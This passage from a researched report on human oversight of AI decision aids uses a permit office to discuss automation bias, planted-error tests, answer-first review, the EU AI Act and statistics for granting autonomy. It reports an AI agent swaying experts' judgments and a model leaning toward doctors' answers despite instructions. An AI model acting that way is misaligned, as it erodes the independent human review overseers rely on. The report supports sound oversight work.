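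The 86% measures the agent's influence, not the analysts' error rate. Both options were defensible every time, so an analyst who took the agent's side hadn't made a mistake, and experts should be open to persuasion by a good argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. The worry for an organisation is that it may be getting one model's leanings 50 times over when it believes it is getting the judgment of 50 people. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) begins from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, and these results count heavily against that assumption.

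The setting probably exaggerates the effect, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure them. They also tested only one task, one profession and one model. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations don't seem enough to account for a 72-point difference produced by coin tosses. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent swayed people.

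The analysts may also have had good reason to listen to the agent. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of another 11 who chose to work without an agent. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors.

### Losing the skill to check

When an officer first starts deferring to the aid, she still knows how to read a certificate. After a few years of approving its proposals, she may lose that skill, and then she will miss things even when she checks conscientiously.

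The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

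The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, carrying out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period against 795 in the first, including those that used the software, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they couldn't adjust for what nobody recorded. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. It may be more likely that the doctors had come to expect a prompt and searched less actively without one, a change of habit that is perhaps easier to reverse.

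In a permit office, the risk is probably greatest for new staff. An officer who has read certificates for ten years already has the skill and would lose it slowly, but a recruit who has only seen certificates with the aid's summary on top may never learn to read them alone.

### People who don't defer

Other research has found people resisting algorithms, sometimes sensibly. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether reports of suspected child abuse or neglect need investigation. A tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong, and the researchers later worked out the correct ones.

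The tool influenced the workers, whose decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the case. This finding is an important counterweight to the laboratory studies because it comes from real work with children's safety at stake. But it shows only that the workers followed the tool more when it was working properly, not that their own decisions were right.

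Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow advice more when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a human expert. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received advice from one or the other on a hypothetical personnel decision. None of the experiments found that participants followed the algorithm more.

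The second experiment did find selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm. A permit officer with this bias would accept the aid's refusals of foreign insurance certificates without checking them, but double-check its refusals of local ones. Her overall approval rate could look acceptable even if the aid's mistakes mostly affected one group.

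The second experiment found selective adherence among members of the public, though people sometimes cite this work as showing it among officials. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and didn't find the pattern. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence may appear among officials as their memories of the scandal fade.

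People can also be averse to algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether to stake their pay on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Yet in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave it less weight, which made them less accurate. Similarly, about 90% of the bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so overriding an aid isn't in itself a sign of good judgment.

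These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people follow a machine more than a person. Herdağdelen and colleagues asked whether people follow an agent at all, and didn't compare it with a human colleague, who might have swayed the analysts just as much. The comparison matters little to the permit office, because a persuasive colleague with an odd view about certificates affects only the files she discusses, while the aid gives its view on every file.

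The other differences probably come from the work itself. The call workers had information that didn't come from the tool, while the analysts got much of theirs through the agent, which wrote the code, explained the options and recommended one. Visible failure seems to matter too. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm make mistakes, while the radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row. An officer could easily show both reactions to the same aid. If it refuses a café for an absurd reason in April, she might reread everything for two weeks, but by June, after several hundred sound proposals, she might be signing them without rereading.

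### What changes as users gain experience

Data on how people supervise a system over months are scarce. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some for Claude Code, whose users can approve each action in advance or let the agent proceed and interrupt it if they don't like what it's doing. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from when it starts until it stops.)

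Interruptions did not fall as users gained experience, as they should have if experience only made people complacent. Anthropic argues, reasonably, that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Less intervention can also accompany better work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over a period when the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

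Other explanations fit the same numbers. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise when approvals stop even if attention stayed the same or fell somewhat. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic didn't measure what share of the agent's errors users caught, which would show whether experienced users supervise better.

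The comparison with a permit office is also loose. A programmer who accepts a bad change often finds out the same afternoon, when the program breaks, and learns what to watch for, whereas an officer may never hear about a bad approval. After 5,000 proposals, she may well have learned that the aid handles dates poorly, because café owners appealed wrongful refusals, but still not know that it overlooks addresses.

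## Keeping human review independent

When an officer signs a wrong proposal under prior approval, the log records that she agreed with the aid. Deference therefore lets the aid's mistakes through and also improves its record. An office that relies on the log may give the aid more autonomy because officers have stopped checking its proposals.

### How deference inflates the record

Suppose the aid gets a share e of renewals wrong and officers catch a share c of those errors. If they never overturn a correct answer, they disagree with the aid only when they catch an error, so:

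recorded agreement = 1 − e × c

If the aid's error rate (e) is 10% and the officers catch half of its errors (c = 50%), the aid makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 renewals and the officers catch 50. Logged agreement is then 95%, although the aid is only 90% accurate. If the officers tire and catch only 20 mistakes, logged agreement rises to 98%. That catch rate is realistic because the inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did about as badly.

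Officers also overturn some correct answers. If they do this to a share f of them, the formula becomes:

recorded agreement = 1 − e × c − (1 − e) × f

If f is 2%, officers overturn 18 of the 900 correct answers, and agreement falls to 93.2%. The agreement rate in the log would match the aid's true accuracy only if the number of correct answers officers overturned happened to equal the number of errors they missed.

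The override rate, meaning the share of proposals that officers change, is just the other side of the agreement rate, and it's equally ambiguous. Suppose it falls from 5% in January to 2% in June, and that officers never overturn a correct answer:

| Per 1,000 renewals | January | June, if the aid improved | June, if officers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's mistakes | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Share that officers catch | 50% | 50% | 20% |
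| Overrides | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes that reach applicants | 50 | 20 | 80 |

If officers are overturning the aid's answers less often, but the office has frozen the aid and the applications haven't become easier, the office can rule out improvement in the aid as the reason. Officers may have stopped overturning correct answers, which would be good, but they may also be deferring to the aid. The shadow record gives an earlier warning of this. If the same aid disagreed with officers on 10% of files in shadow and on 5% once they could see its answers, then seeing the answers changed their decisions. Some of that change may come from the aid correcting officers' mistakes, but the office shouldn't assume all of it does.

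### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

The office can measure c directly by planting errors. An analyst takes an old file whose correct answer the insurer has confirmed, changes the name, attaches a wrong proposal and slips the file into the officer's queue. The software holds back any letter the officer signs, then tells her the file was a test.

Suppose officers catch 20 of 40 planted errors, so c is about 50%. The analyst also checks the month's real overrides and finds that 50 of them corrected a genuine mistake. If officers catch half of the aid's mistakes, it must have made about 50 / 0.5 = 100. If she has no time to check every override, she can plant correct proposals as well, to estimate f, and use:

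e = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

With an override rate of 6.8%, f at 2% and c at 50%, the aid's estimated error rate is 4.8 / 48, or 10% again. The estimate is rough because catching 20 of 40 is consistent with a catch rate from about 35% to 65%, which would put the error rate between 8% and 14%.

The analyst can take realistic errors from the shadow log, but the mistakes it shows are mostly ones that an officer avoided when she decided the file herself. Mistakes that officers tend to share with the aid, such as overlooking an old address, are logged as agreements. If the analyst plants only errors that officers avoided, her estimates of c and of the aid's accuracy will be too high. She should also plant the errors that the adjudicator found among the agreed files.

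Planting errors is a more reliable way to test officers' checking than asking them how carefully they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Those who missed the defect were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed it, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

#### What airports have learned

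Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea of planting targets back at least to 1964, when Broadbent discussed it for people who monitor radar or inspect industrial goods. Airports now do it routinely with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection works. The system puts a fictional item into 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows her whether the item was fictional. If it was, she examines the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. The system records her hit rate, the share of fictional items she detects, and EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is below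 a threshold.

The study analysed about 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that planted cases measure the ability to detect real threats.

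Judging one person takes many planted cases, though. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 cases per screener. If the permit office planted errors at a similar rate of 3%, it would plant 30 a month, which would take about 4.5 officer hours. Each of five officers would see six a month and need well over a year to reach 100. The office can therefore estimate its team's catch rate, but it should not rank its officers.

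The airport data also show how planted cases can mislead:

- They can be too easy. Screeners caught 79% of the real items in covert tests, but a higher share of the planted ones. One reason may be that planted images can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had screeners rate a sample of images, and Buser and colleagues put the share that looked unrealistic at about a third.
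- People get to know them. The airport's average hit rate rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had just seen the same images before. Scores near the maximum also stop distinguishing good screeners from very good ones.
- A hit rate by itself rewards suspicion, because a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%. Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms. Hofer, who compared ways of scoring X-ray screeners, recommends measures that take false alarms into account, rather than the hit rate alone.

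In the permit office, planted errors that are too easy to spot make the aid look better than it is. If officers catch 75% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones, and they correct 50 real errors, the office will estimate that the aid made 67 mistakes when it made 100.

Planting errors also changes how well reviewers perform. People are worse at finding things that rarely occur, and one purpose of threat image projection is to make threats appear more often. An officer who knows that a few files each week are tests will probably read all of them more carefully. This is a benefit, but the measured catch rate holds only while the planting continues. If the office plants errors for a month, grants the AI more autonomy based on the result and then stops planting, it no longer knows what share of errors its reviewers catch.

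An easier check is to count the mistakes that surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each piece of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, what defects turned up afterwards and how long they took to find. The permit office could keep similar records, using mistakes that come to light in appeals, inspections and the following year's renewals. This counts real errors rather than invented ones, but it misses any that nobody discovers.

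### Answering before seeing the aid's answer

Planted cases measure officers' deference to the aid, but the office also wants to prevent it. The most direct way is to make the officer record her own decision before she sees the aid's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of this with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw the suggestions at once. Others first had to answer on their own, click a button to ask for help, or wait 30 seconds. Researchers call requirements like these cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgments and push people to think.

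When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, the results were:

| | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion at once | 64% | 8% |
| Had to answer, ask or wait first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think reduced deference, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. Across all the meals, where the AI was usually right, forcing made almost no difference (57% correct against 56%), so its benefit on the wrong suggestions must have come with a small loss on the right ones. Participants also found these versions more complex to use.

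In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the software's answers from the start, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing them. When the software flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the second group was right more often than the first when the software was wrong (66% against 62%), but less often when the software was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these last two differences could easily be due to chance.

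The radiologists who answered first then hardly used the software, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with it. Surprisingly, they took no longer than the other group, and both spent roughly three minutes an image.

In a more recent trial, reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that mattered most for patients. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with it, so being swayed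 by it usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well doctors catch an AI's errors.

In the study's answer-first group, doctors pasted their own answers in with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but an exploratory analysis suggested that it leaned towards the doctor's view anyway. An office should never give the aid an officer's answer before the aid has produced its own, or the two will agree more often for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

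These experiments suggest that answer-first review improves decisions modestly. It's much more valuable for judging the aid, because the officer's first answer can't have come from the aid. The office should score the aid against that first answer and record the final answer separately. This effectively continues the shadow run after the aid has gone live.

A reviewer takes 12 minutes to answer from scratch, so doing this for every renewal would take 200 hours a month, the same as having no aid. Doing it for a random 100 files would add about five hours to the 150 that prior approval already takes, plus the time to compare answers.

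### Second reviewers, unaided days and caseloads

Another remedy is to have a second officer decide a sample of files without seeing either earlier answer, as the adjudicator did with the shadow log. Under prior approval, the useful files to sample are those where the first officer accepted the aid's proposal. Suppose she accepted 950 proposals and corrected 50 genuine errors. A colleague redoes one in five of the accepted files (190) and finds ten mistakes. This suggests that she missed about 50 mistakes, so the aid made about 100 in total and she caught half.

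A blind second review gives the same estimates as planting errors and uses the aid's real mistakes. But it takes 38 hours, and it can't reveal errors that the second officer would also make. An office could reasonably plant errors every month and do a blind second review twice a year to check that the planted errors aren't too easy to catch.

The case for periods of unaided work is weaker. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that people may lose skills when they always have help, but it didn't test whether regular days without the software would prevent this. Unaided days are still worth having because, if the aid keeps answering in the background, each one is also a small shadow run. One working day in 20 would cover about 50 renewals, though only two or three would be refusals.

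Research on vigilance gives some support for limiting caseloads. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports that people often get worse at spotting rare targets within 30 minutes, and cites a study in which airport screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Reading a permit file for nine minutes is a different kind of work, so the office shouldn't copy these times. It could compare how often reviewers catch planted errors at 40 files a day and at 50, and set the limit accordingly.

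These measures only work if managers want careful review. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), University of Michigan professor Ben Green points out that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that throughput targets shouldn't hurt the careers of reviewers who override the system. It also recommends asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the system; otherwise, agreeing is always less work.

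### Why explanations don't reliably help

An officer who can see the aid's reasoning may still not notice when it's wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the people who chose the right ingredient only 8% of the time had explanations in front of them, so the explanations gave little protection. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. The experiment can't show that explanations increased deference, because it didn't include suggestions without them.

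The explanation "Refuse, insurance ends 11 March" is part of what leads the officer to misread the certificate. She would be better off with a task that could prove the aid wrong, such as typing in the expiry date from the insurer's record before the proposal appears. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and make performance worse. The office should probably limit such steps to refusals and the kinds of file where the aid has a record of mistakes.

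### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight as of 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias).

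These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, because a recent amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Using AI to help decide permits for café tables is probably not high-risk under the Act, but the permit office could still use the article as a checklist.

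The article has a large gap as a checklist, because an officer can know all about automation bias and still miss the date. It sets no catch rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it. For instance, the provider designs the screen, but the permit office decides how many files an officer must process each day.

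The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. If two reviewers each catch half the errors independently, together they catch 75%. If the second can see that the first approved the identification, or if both find the same errors hard to spot, they will catch fewer.

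### Does human review make a bad system acceptable?

Green (2021) argues that rules like this create a false sense of security, which legitimises faulty algorithms. He argues that they also let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause, since the agency can say that a person checked every decision.

This could happen at the permit office. Officers working alone get about 41 renewals in 1,000 wrong. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time and officers catch half of its errors, 50 wrong decisions go out. That is about nine more than without the aid, even though the log shows 95% agreement and a human signature on every letter. To break even, officers would have to catch at least 59 of the aid's 100 errors without overturning any correct answers. If the council bought the aid only because someone promised that a person would check every proposal, that promise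 led to more wrong decisions.

The best reply is that Green's argument applies to review that nobody has tested. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that catching errors depends on how easy the errors are to detect, how capable the overseer is and what she can do about them, and it expects organisations to evaluate whether their oversight works. The permit office can improve all three by giving officers access to the insurer's records, training them on the aid's known mistakes and letting them overrule it without penalty. If a test with planted errors then showed that officers catch 80% of mistakes, 20 wrong decisions in 1,000 would go out, about half as many as before the office had an aid. People can also do better than the laboratory studies suggest, as the child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County did when their tool showed faulty scores.

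Green wouldn't object to much of this. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show empirically that its planned form of human oversight works. That evidence is hard to find in existing research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on the subject is either conceptual or comes from controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. The office can collect its own evidence before launch by giving officers a few hundred old files with the aid's real proposals from the shadow run, including the wrong ones. Officers will probably be more alert in this test than after six months of routine work, so the office would need to keep planting errors after launch.

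Even an excellent catch rate wouldn't show whether the council should let software propose refusals at all. Green proposes putting that question to democratic review and barring the agency from adopting the algorithm without public approval.

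## How much evidence a step up requires

Suppose the council has agreed to let software issue permits. An adjudicator has checked the aid's answers to 250 renewals and found no errors. The head of licensing must decide whether that is enough to let the aid act before anyone checks its answers. Even a mediocre aid might produce a clean record in a week of easy files, so she needs to know how bad the aid could be and still get all 250 right.

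### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the aid gets a share p of renewals wrong, and its errors are independent of one another. Its chance of getting n files right in a row is then (1 − p)^n. For 250 files, that chance is 37% if the error rate is 0.4%, 5% if it is 1.2% and 0.6% if it is 2%. Researchers usually rule out an error rate if it would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. By that convention, the record rules out only error rates above about 1.2%.

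To find the limit for any number of files, the analyst sets the chance to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication and might conclude that it doesn't happen to their patients.

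| Error rate to rule out | Files needed, with no errors | Adjudicator's time at 12 minutes a file |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 12 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 60 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 599 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 6,000 hours |

The last row is the permit office's entire caseload for two and a half years.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the same formula to AI agents that run commands on a company's computers. They criticise the rule of thumb that an agent may act alone after ten clean approvals, because that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They sell a product that controls such agents, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

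The 25.9% is an upper limit rather than a forecast. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure on the eleventh action would be 1 in 12, or about 8%. After 250 clean renewals, the chance of failure on the next one would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can do harm when people base later decisions on them, and recommends using everything known about the event instead. The office could reasonably use the 1.2% limit to decide on the step up and a best estimate to plan staffing for appeals.

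A low error rate can still produce many wrong letters. At 1.2%, the aid would make 12 mistakes a month. The office may find it easier to start with the number of mistakes it would tolerate in a year. If it would tolerate 24 in 12,000 renewals, it needs to rule out an error rate of 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 clean files.

### Records that contain errors

Most records contain errors, and requiring an error-free one rejects many good aids. An aid that is wrong only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of making no errors in 299 files. The office can allow some errors if it checks more files. To rule out an error rate of 1%, it needs 473 files if one answer is wrong, 628 if two are, and 773 if three are. A test of 1,950 files that allows 12 errors would pass the 0.5% aid about 80% of the time and a 1% aid only about 5% of the time. However, that test would take the adjudicator 390 hours.

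The agreement rate measured in a small test can be well above or below the true rate. Suppose the aid agrees with the reference standard on 95 of 100 files. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so the aid may be wrong on as few as one file in 50 or as many as one in nine. (The confidence level means that if the office drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.)

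If the office's pass mark is 95 out of 100 files, an aid with a true rate of 90% passes about 6% of the time. An aid with a true rate of 95% passes only 62% of the time, so more than a third of the aids that should pass will fail. With 300 files and a pass mark of 279, the weaker aid passes about 5% of the time and the better one about 95%.

### Is the aid as good as the officers?

The office may care less about a fixed error rate than about whether applicants would be worse off than they are now. The standard medical design for this is the non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the existing one by more than a set amount, called the margin. The new treatment passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference is on the acceptable side of the margin.

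The permit office can run this test on its shadow log. It only has to adjudicate the files where the aid and the officer disagreed, because a mistake they share counts equally against both. Aid B disagreed with the officers on 50 files in 1,000. The adjudicator sided with the officers on 30 and with the aid on 20, so the aid made ten more mistakes than the officers, a difference of 1 percentage point. The standard error of that difference is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements divided by the number of files, which is √50 / 1,000, or 0.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from 0.4 points better than the officers to 2.4 points worse.

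Suppose the office has set a margin of 2 points, or 20 extra wrong decisions a month. Aid B fails, because it could be 2.4 points worse. If the same pattern continues for three months, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 1.8 points worse, and aid B passes. By then the office has good evidence that the aid is worse than its officers, but the aid still counts as "non-inferior" because it is worse by less than the office said it would accept.

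The choice of margin therefore depends on a judgment about harm, which can't be derived from statistics. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, says researchers should fix the margin in advance and justify it by the loss that patients could accept. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a loss that matters, the draft says researchers should admit this rather than pick a margin they can achieve. It also says they shouldn't justify a wider margin by arguing that the new treatment will probably have other advantages. The permit office should likewise set its margin without regard to the aid's speed, though it will be tempted to allow a wider one because the aid is faster. It can weigh speed against accuracy once it has measured both. It should also set separate margins for wrongful refusals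 and wrongful approvals, because they harm different people.

Careless work makes this kind of test easier to pass. If the adjudicator settled the 50 disagreements by tossing a coin, the estimated difference would be about zero, with an interval of 1.4 points either way, and aid B would pass after one month. The European draft similarly notes that poorly run trials make two treatments look more alike than they are.

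Showing that an AI does not cause too many more rare errors can take a very large trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after screening has missed them and before the next round is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The trial's margin allowed an increase of up to 20%, so the whole confidence interval had to be below 1.20. It ran from 0.65 to 1.18, which means that even with more than 100,000 women, the trial only just excluded the margin. The autonomy it tested was also modest, since at least one radiologist read every scan and the AI helped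 to decide whether a second did.

### Checking every month

An office that collects evidence continuously will want to check it continuously, but each check gives a weak aid another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the office tests the aid on 100 new files each month and promotes it the first time it gets at least 95 right. An aid with a true accuracy of 90% has a 6% chance of passing in any one month, but a 30% chance of passing at least once in six months and a 51% chance in a year, even though every test is equally strict.

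A counter that resets after each error has the same flaw. In Taneja and Weber's scheme, an agent needs 59 approvals in a row to show a failure rate below 5%, and any rejection resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to pass. They present this as the rule's burden on the people doing the approving, but it also shows that an agent that isn't good enough eventually passes. By the same formula, an aid that is wrong 10% of the time would pass after about 5,000 renewals, or five months at the permit office. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for training AI agents under supervision, bases promotion on correction rates in separate blocks of outputs. This stops one good run from counting twice, but doesn't by itself correct for repeated attempts.

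Adding each month's files to one growing total has limited benefit, because each new test of the total is another chance for a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated a fair coin and tested it for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Each test had a 5% false alarm rate, but at least one of the five raised a false alarm in 16.5% of simulations. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that anyone who checks such a test continuously, with no end date, is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

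The simplest remedy is to choose the number of files in advance and look once. Sequential tests allow the office to look whenever it likes. One version works like a series of bets against the aid being too weak. Suppose the office wants to rule out a true rate of 90% and hopes the aid is right 97% of the time. It starts a score at 1 and updates it after every file:

- If the aid is right, multiply the score by 0.97 / 0.90, or 1.078.
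- If the aid is wrong, multiply it by 0.03 / 0.10, or 0.3.
- If the score reaches 20, the aid passes.

If the aid's true rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the office checks it. If the true rate is below 90%, the chance is smaller still. An aid that makes no mistakes passes after 40 files, and it needs about 16 more correct answers to make up for each mistake. An aid that is right 97% of the time needs a little over 80 files on average.

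Sequential tests can also save work. In a worked example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a fixed-size test needs about 109 trials to check whether an agent still passes 90% of its tasks or has slipped to 80%. A sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent still passes 90%, and 34 if it has slipped. Checking the results early doesn't have to weaken the final result. In *Anytime Validity is Free*, Koning and van Meer (2025) prove that every valid fixed-size test has a sequential version that gives the same result if it runs to the end. In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) offer a practical method that stops once the planned test is likely enough to succeed, even if the remaining cases come from an aid that isn't good enough.

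### Small groups and rare kinds of case

The aid can have a low overall error rate and still fail one group of applicants. Suppose 20 of the month's 1,000 renewals come with foreign insurance certificates, and the aid gets six of those wrong but only four of the other 980. Its error rate is 1% overall but 30% for businesses with foreign insurers.

A random sample of 250 files would contain about five foreign certificates, and the aid has a 17% chance of getting all five right. If it gets one or two wrong, the analyst may well attribute the errors to bad luck.

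The rule of three applies to each group separately. To rule out an error rate of 5% on foreign certificates, the office needs 59 of them with no errors, and that many take three months to arrive. If it decides only two Christmas-market stall cases a month on average, the same evidence takes two and a half years, and even 10,000 correct answers about cafés don't count towards it. The office can gather evidence faster by running the aid on old files of the rare kinds. Where it doesn't have enough of those, it should leave the decisions with officers.

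If the aid refuses only 12 of the 250 applicants and all 12 refusals are correct, its true error rate on refusals could still be as high as 22%. The record that seemed to limit errors to 1.2% is therefore very weak evidence about refusals, the decisions that close businesses.

Testing many groups also creates the repeated-attempts problem. Suppose the office tests ten groups, each with a 5% chance of passing an aid that is barely too weak. If the aid is barely too weak in all ten, there's a 40% chance that it passes in at least one. The office can reduce that to 5% by allowing each group a 0.5% chance, which raises the requirement for each group from 59 clean files to 104. It runs a similar risk if it tries several rules for when the aid should escalate and keeps the one with the best results. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method that tests the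 candidate rules together, so that the limit on errors still holds for the rule the organisation picks.

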